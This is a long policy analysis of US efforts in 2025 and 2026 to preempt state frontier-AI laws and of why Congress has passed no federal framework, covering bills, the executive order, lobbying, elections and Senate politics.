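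Congress may also have lacked the power to pass the moratorium. Hung (2026) examines it under the anti-commandeering doctrine, which stops Congress from giving orders to state governments. In 2018 the Supreme Court used that doctrine to strike down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting. Congress may still regulate private companies and override state rules that interfere with that regulation. A moratorium without federal AI rules looks somewhat like the betting law. Its defenders could reply that it gave companies a right to be free of state regulation, much as a 1978 law did for airlines. A federal framework that imposed real duties on developers would largely avoid the problem.

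### The order and its task force

That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Congress did not pass one, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

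*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the order's main parts. The attorney general was to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. Agencies were to consider withholding grants, including part of a $42.5 billion broadband program, from states with such laws. The order criticized one law by name, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced with a milder one.

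A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. Two Supreme Court cases about pigs show why having a federal statute matters. In 2012 the Court struck down California's rules on slaughtering pigs that could not walk, because a federal meat inspection law expressly barred extra state requirements. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The farmers had no federal statute to rely on and argued only that California was interfering with interstate commerce. The task force would be in much the same position if it sued over SB 53.

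States continued to pass AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI by June. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah. This was difficult because governors and attorneys general from both parties had opposed preemption before Trump signed the order, especially for child safety laws.

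### How the 2026 bills treat state law

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. Members of Congress have since written narrower versions.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model | Three years |
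| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules on catastrophic risk | Permanently |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | None that are stronger than the federal rules | – |

The June draft defined "development" as everything a developer does to a model before releasing it, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. According to Roll Call, Representative Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

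Bullock expects courts would have applied the June draft to many other laws, because courts look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In the 2012 pig case, the Court treated California's partial ban on meat sales as an order to slaughterhouses. A state law on chatbots and children might similarly count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

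The sponsors narrowed the clause in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan said the clause targets closely related state safety laws and named the three above as examples. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own agencies. Ordinary negligence law would also still apply.

The July wording still has problems. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new, because they were already in force. The bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports, but does not clearly cover direct safety rules, such as a duty to be able to shut a model down. Read literally, the bill could override SB 53 but allow a much tougher law like SB 1047. A court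 might still find that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme.

Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place. It lacks Obernolte's support, so the clearest sign of a shift toward keeping those laws is one Democrat's bill. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company has said it will rewrite that wording.

### One rule for a national market

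The sponsors of the June draft pointed out that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", in an article quoted by DLA Piper. Developers cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so one strict state could in practice determine which models the whole country gets. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July bill partly because it offered uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

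Knapp replies that the patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting a national standard. Knapp is right about the three frontier laws, since none of them forbids what another requires. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires the auditor Illinois requires has dealt with their biggest differences.

The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. A pending Michigan bill measures developers by what they spend on computing, and could apply to individual models that cost as little as $5 million. If ten states each chose a different definition, a small developer might need lawyers just to find out which laws covered it. States have also introduced hundreds of AI bills on other subjects, where their approaches vary much more, but overriding SB 53 would not affect those bills.

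Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, that states lack the capacity to run a complicated program. SB 315 requires audits to follow generally accepted standards but gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write those standards for AI, so little stops developers from choosing lenient auditors. In California, xAI satisfied SB 53 with a cursory safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York gave some rulemaking power to its Department of Financial Services, which must now supervise software companies on the other side of the country. The Commerce Department has written technical rules for decades and could do this work better if Congress paid for the staff.

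National security is also a reason for a federal regulator, which could test models against classified information and work with other governments. These are good reasons for Congress to create a federal system, but they don't justify stopping states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

### What the public could lose

California's SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, while every federal duty is still a proposal. Bullock notes that the June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. CSIS describes the states as test beds, where the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. Illinois then tried the audits that California and New York had dropped. All three governors signed their laws after the Senate vote in July 2025, so the moratorium would probably have prevented these experiments and left Congress with fewer state rules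 to draw on.

State officials also do not answer to the president. A federal attorney general might be reluctant to sue a developer the president liked, or too eager to sue one the president disliked. The July bill would preserve some independence by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but they could not enforce anything stronger. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, complained that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". He argued that states had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

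The most immediate danger is that some state duties would end before the matching federal duties begin. ARI warns that the July bill would override state laws at once, although the federal market for private verifiers would take years to build. For a year after the bill became law, California could not make developers publish safety frameworks and Illinois could not require audits, even though the equivalent federal duties would not have started. Developers would still have to report on new models during that year. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent begins.

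Bullock worries even more that a broad federal override would block laws that states have not written yet. If models become much more dangerous in 2028, a state might respond within months, because states have found it far easier than Congress has to pass AI laws.

### Floors, expiry dates and "reverse federalism"

A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves states free to require more, as federal health privacy rules do. For AI, a floor would protect people in states that have passed nothing, without creating a gap in protection elsewhere. Developers would still have to follow every stricter state law. States could reduce that burden by accepting a federal report in place of their own, and according to KPMG (2026), the state frontier laws already include an option to defer to federal rules.

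The Clean Air Act offers another compromise. It lets California set stricter car emissions standards with federal permission, and other states may copy those standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. A similar arrangement for AI would limit the variety of state rules while keeping one alternative to the federal standard. It would also be politically fragile, because Congress could revoke the permission, as it did with three of California's in 2025.

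Under preemption limited to catastrophic risk, Congress would override state rules on safety reports, audits and incidents only where it provided federal rules on the same subjects. Bullock calls this "one-to-one" preemption and considers it a very reasonable compromise. The July bill comes close, though ARI fears that loose drafting could extend its preemption to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

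An expiry date limits the damage if Congress gets the bargain wrong. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but so would the main duties it placed on developers. If Congress then failed to agree on a renewal, the states would get their powers back and the federal safety rules would disappear. It would be safer to let only the preemption expire. Developers would then have a reason to ask Congress for an updated law, and the federal safety rules would stay in force in the meantime.

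OpenAI has promoted a different route, which it calls "reverse federalism". States would pass closely matching laws until these worked as a national standard, which Congress could later adopt. This has already begun to happen in New York, where the legislature first passed a bill that defined covered models partly by their training cost, but the final version switched to California's definition.

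Matching state laws are convenient for companies, but they can all share the same mistake. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that only three models exceeded the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI. A dangerous model trained with less computation could fall outside all of these laws. If one state had picked a different test, legislators elsewhere could have compared the results.

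### Whose voters should decide?

California, New York and Illinois have about 72 million residents, a little over a fifth of the country. Their laws are passed by elected legislatures, so they meet the democratic test for a public framework as well as a federal statute would. But someone in Texas who uses the same models can't vote for those legislatures. The more these laws work as a national standard, the harder it is to justify leaving that standard to three states. Congress is the only legislature that people in every state help elect, though residents of Washington, D.C., and the territories have no voting members.

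This gives Congress a good claim to set national rules, but not to forbid rules altogether. Under the 2025 moratorium, voters in every state would have lost the power to regulate AI through their legislatures without gaining any federal protection. The December order has an even weaker democratic basis, because it uses lawsuits and grant money to pursue a policy that Congress had declined to enact.

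A federal floor preserves the most democratic control, since voters can seek stronger protection from either their state or the federal government. But it also gives large states more influence over the rest of the country. A federal ceiling avoids that imbalance, but only Congress can correct a mistake. If the ceiling has no expiry date, 41 senators can keep an outdated rule in place for all 50 states.

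## Why has Congress not passed a framework?

Members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills in 2025 and 2026, but none that set safety rules for frontier developers has become law. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for a federal framework in March 2026. Five months later, no framework had left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

Other AI bills got further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven that House committees had approved, though none had reached the floor by September 17. The House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs on September 16, but Saxena seems to have counted it separately.

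| Measure | How far it got |
|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, on sexual images published without consent | Became law in May 2025 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Passed the House inside a budget bill; the Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Bill on data centers' electricity costs | Passed the House in September 2026 |
| Eleven other House AI bills | Cleared committee by September 2026 but had no floor vote |
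| Frontier bill by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed the bill without objection, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The harm was easy to understand, and teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them came to Washington to describe it. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and Meta, which would have to obey it, supported it. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce it, so Congress did not have to design a new regulator.

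Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Senate sponsors of the Take It Down Act, which covers fake intimate images, later worked with John Thune on the frontier bill but could not reach agreement. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 29 the talks had stalled.

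### Sixty votes and a short calendar

The Senate's 60-vote rule, the most familiar explanation, does not apply in the House, where a simple majority is enough. The eleven bills stalled there because the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, as they did in November 2025 over the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. But they have to agree on a text first, and Roll Call found in September that no AI safety bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support".

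The rule affects bills long before anyone votes, because Senate leaders are reluctant to use floor time on a bill that lacks 60 supporters. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, told reporters he saw no solution ready for a vote and pointed to the tight schedule. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress.

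The rule did not stop the 2025 moratorium, however, because its sponsors had put it in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

Running out of time is often only a temporary setback for a bill. The Take It Down Act first passed the Senate in December 2024 and died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and it was law by May. A bill whose supporters still disagree about its main provisions won't pass as quickly after it is reintroduced.

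Sponsors can avoid some of these obstacles by adding their text to a bill that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense bill. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 this way. The act coordinated federal AI research and required NIST to write voluntary guidance on AI risks. Trump vetoed the defense bill for reasons unrelated to the act, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

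Adding a framework to a must-pass bill helps only if the few people negotiating the bill's final text want it there. This method also weakens the democratic case for a statute. If Congress put a frontier AI law inside a defense bill of several thousand pages, members would cast a recorded vote for it, but most would never debate it or have a chance to reject it separately.

### Which committee would be in charge?

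The bills would place the government's AI work in different departments. FRONTIER would use the Commerce Department, the bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test models, and the kill-switch bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let Homeland Security order shutdowns. Different committees oversee those departments, so the choice of regulator also affects which committee chairs gain influence. In the Senate, any broad bill would also involve the chairs of the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and the Judiciary Committee, which handles most questions of liability.

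As majority leader in 2023, Chuck Schumer tried to involve all the committees. He expected each to say how AI affected its own subjects, and in July he predicted a package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. He also admitted that AI was "a very difficult issue" because it was so broad and moving so quickly (Michigan Public, 2023). In May 2024 his Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page roadmap that mostly advised the committees on what to consider, and no law on frontier AI followed. The process taught many senators the basics of AI, but nobody was responsible for turning the committees' ideas into one bill.

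Several Democrats now want a select committee, a panel set up for one subject. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan committee to hold hearings on subjects including national security, jobs, children and energy, according to Sen. Gallego's office.

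On November 19, Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new Democratic majority, that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked both men for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggested a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported the next day that Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails quickly.

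Whether such a committee would speed things up depends on whether it could write bills. In 2007 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected to losing control of the subject, and the new panel got no power to approve legislation. It held many hearings, but a 2009 climate bill still had to go through Energy and Commerce, and the bill died in the Senate. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, by contrast, could write its own bills, and its chairman used that power in 1957 to make the expert panel's reactor reports public.

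Hickenlooper wrote that his committee would "complement" the existing ones, which sounds more like the 2007 version. That would make it easier to create, since no chair would lose much power, but it would not solve the problem of divided authority.

### Does Congress know enough?

Congress used to have its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, under a board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber. The office produced about 750 studies. In 1983, for example, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and Congress banned most private employers from doing so five years later. In 1995, when the office had about 140 permanent staff, a new Republican majority ended its funding to save about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so reopening it would require only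 new funding.

Its studies often took 18 months or more, which critics already considered slow in the 1990s. An 18-month study of Fable begun on its release day would appear after the model was obsolete.

Congress has replaced some of what it lost. The Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that now has more than 100 people, and the Congressional Research Service employs about 600 people to cover all subjects. Representative Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Representative Lieu studied computer science. The two led a House task force that published 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024.

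Outside groups also pay for technical fellows to work in congressional offices. The fellows provide expertise that the offices lack, but the arrangement raises a question about who chooses the experts. Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* in 2023 that one fellowship's money came largely from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic.

State laws are the clearest evidence that a shortage of experts is not the main obstacle. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws although none of their legislatures has a research staff to match Congress's. They mostly avoided technical judgments by requiring companies to publish and follow their own plans, and Congress could do the same now. More expertise would matter for harder provisions, such as deciding what evidence should be enough to block a model, a question members might settle sooner if they understood it better.

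### What the industry spent

AI companies have increased their lobbying quickly from a low base. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported more than $24 million in 2024.

More money went to elections. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). That was about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts in outside spending on all congressional races.

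Two rival networks accounted for most of the AI money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

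| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | More than $4 million for Darline Graham, Republican (Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group) | Rogers lost |
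| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican (Alliance for a Better Future) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary (Public First) | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican (Public First) | Evans lost |

The New York primary was by far the most expensive. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores because he had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Public First outspent Leading the Future, but Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier representative by defeating Bores.

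After that race the networks became cautious. A week before the general election, Sledge analyzed federal records and found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the cryptocurrency and AI industries had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Most of the wasted money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. Republicans also lost many seats that year for reasons unrelated to AI, so the results are weak evidence of how voters judged the AI groups' message.

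Election results don't fully measure the influence of campaign money, because spending against one candidate can also scare others. A member who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to support AI regulation, and nobody outside that member's office would know. But Leading the Future started only in August 2025, after Schumer's effort had failed and the Senate had rejected the moratorium, so it cannot explain why Congress did nothing before then.

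The industry has not gotten what it wanted from Congress either. Leading the Future wants a light federal law that overrides state laws, and Congress has so far refused to pass one. Political spending has probably done more to divide supporters of legislation than to build a majority against it.

### Should companies write the bills?

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress in the fall, and OpenAI published a blueprint. Critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to control it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that capture is the normal result, because a few companies with a lot at stake organize better than millions of people who each have a little at stake.

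Congress has passed company-drafted text before. In 2013 the *New York Times* found that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a rule on risky financial trades. The provision became law the next year as part of a must-pass spending bill.

Companies can reply that nobody else understands the technology well enough. Developers do know things about their models that no legislator can look up, and a bill written without their help might demand tests that don't exist. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out rules for regulating itself first, and Congress could then "codify some of them", according to Roll Call.

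Developers know how their models behave, which is a good reason to question them closely but a weaker one to let them draft the law. That knowledge gives them no special insight into how much risk the public should accept or who should bear the burden of proof in court. Outsiders with access can also learn a lot. Researchers from METR and Redwood needed only three weeks to find serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Congress could write the duties itself and ask companies to comment publicly on whether those duties are technically possible.

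Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), warn that people often allege capture on weak evidence. They require proof that a policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry caused the move. Anthropic's draft is evidence of an attempt to influence Congress, which is legal and common. It does not meet their standard for capture, because Congress has not adopted it and the company supports stricter rules than many of its competitors do.

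Capture is also a poor explanation for why Congress has passed no law. If Congress did what AI companies asked, it would have passed the moratorium. Suspicion of capture has probably hurt a bill's chances more than capture itself, because safety advocates have opposed bills they thought too friendly to developers, and those bills were the most likely to attract Republicans.

### The president and China

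Trump's position has depended on the type of law. He asked Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, but he opposes restrictions on American developers. In September, after the industry warned about the dangers of its own models, he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord.

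The president's opposition makes a bill politically riskier for Republicans to support and raises the possibility of a veto. But his support has not been enough to pass a bill, as the moratorium showed. Tillis, who openly disagreed with the word "hoax", is not running again, but some Republicans with careers ahead of them have also ignored the president's view. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill that same week. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to put "a little more process around it".

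Speaker Mike Johnson made the best-known argument against new rules. He said companies could choose to slow down, but a moratorium on developing AI would mean "we will lose our edge to China". A more capable Chinese model could help China's military and intelligence services, and a law that binds only American developers would not make that model safer.

But Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, which none of the three main frontier bills would impose. Reporting incidents or protecting model weights from theft takes little time, and better security would make it harder for China to catch up by stealing American models. His argument is stronger against SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities and MONITOR's approval requirement, which could delay a model for months.

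China has its own security assessments, so American developers would not be the only ones facing a check before release. This only partly answers the argument, because Chinese officials could rush a favored company through.

Congress can regulate a technology while racing a rival to develop it, as it did with nuclear reactors in 1954. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wants to do the same with AI, racing China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated.

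### Popular, but not urgent

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent chose not far enough and 21 percent too far. Pew's question involved no trade-off, but one that Gallup asked 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025 did. They chose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Eighty percent, including majorities of both parties, chose the rules, and 9 percent chose speed.

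Both polls were conducted before the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. Neither included questions about licensing, private verifiers or state laws, the issues members of Congress disagree about. A voter who wants "rules" might be satisfied by FRONTIER, SAFE or a much weaker bill, so a senator who opposes all three can still claim to agree with the public.

Broad support for a policy also has little effect if few people base their vote on it. In 2013, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for more gun sales, but a Senate proposal fell short with 54 votes, partly because opponents cared more about the issue than supporters did. On frontier safety, the companies and a few advocacy groups follow every draft, while most voters have never heard of a verifier.

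Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. People who live near a data center can see the building and their electricity bill, and they know whom to blame. Their anger probably helps explain why the House passed a bill on the subject. The bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need, but not to impose the charge. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the electricity measure before Congress as "relatively toothless".

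### What changes on January 3?

The new Democratic majorities will remove the obstacle that stopped the House bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to replace Johnson as speaker, can bring an AI bill to the floor and pass it without Republican votes. In September he cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's efforts on AI. In the Senate, Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, wants independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposes overriding state laws in exchange for weak standards. A new two-year period for passing bills will also begin.

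Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas without Republican help. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned investigations of AI companies, data centers and the industry's ties to the White House. Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The investigations could produce the evidence needed for a good statute or use up the committees' time. Investigating Commerce would also make it more awkward to put a powerful new AI regulator there.

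The 60-vote rule will still apply. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, three more than the election-night count but still four short of 60. Hawley has his testing bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a kill-switch bill in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A narrow testing or shutdown bill therefore looks achievable. A law requiring every frontier model to wait for approval would be much harder to pass. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators, even on Hickenlooper's count, and dozens of House Republicans.

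Democrats also disagree among themselves. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that favored compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping rules, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the Great American AI Act draft. The Senate leadership contest showed a similar split. According to O'Rourke (2026), a former Texas congressman who thinks Schumer has failed to respond with enough urgency, Van Hollen called for aggressive regulation, a ban on recursive self-improvement and liability for developers, but the caucus chose Schumer. Senators choose a leader for many reasons, so the vote does not establish their views on AI policy. Schumer, who relied on the committees in 2023, will again decide how the Senate handles AI, and he has not said whether he will change his approach.
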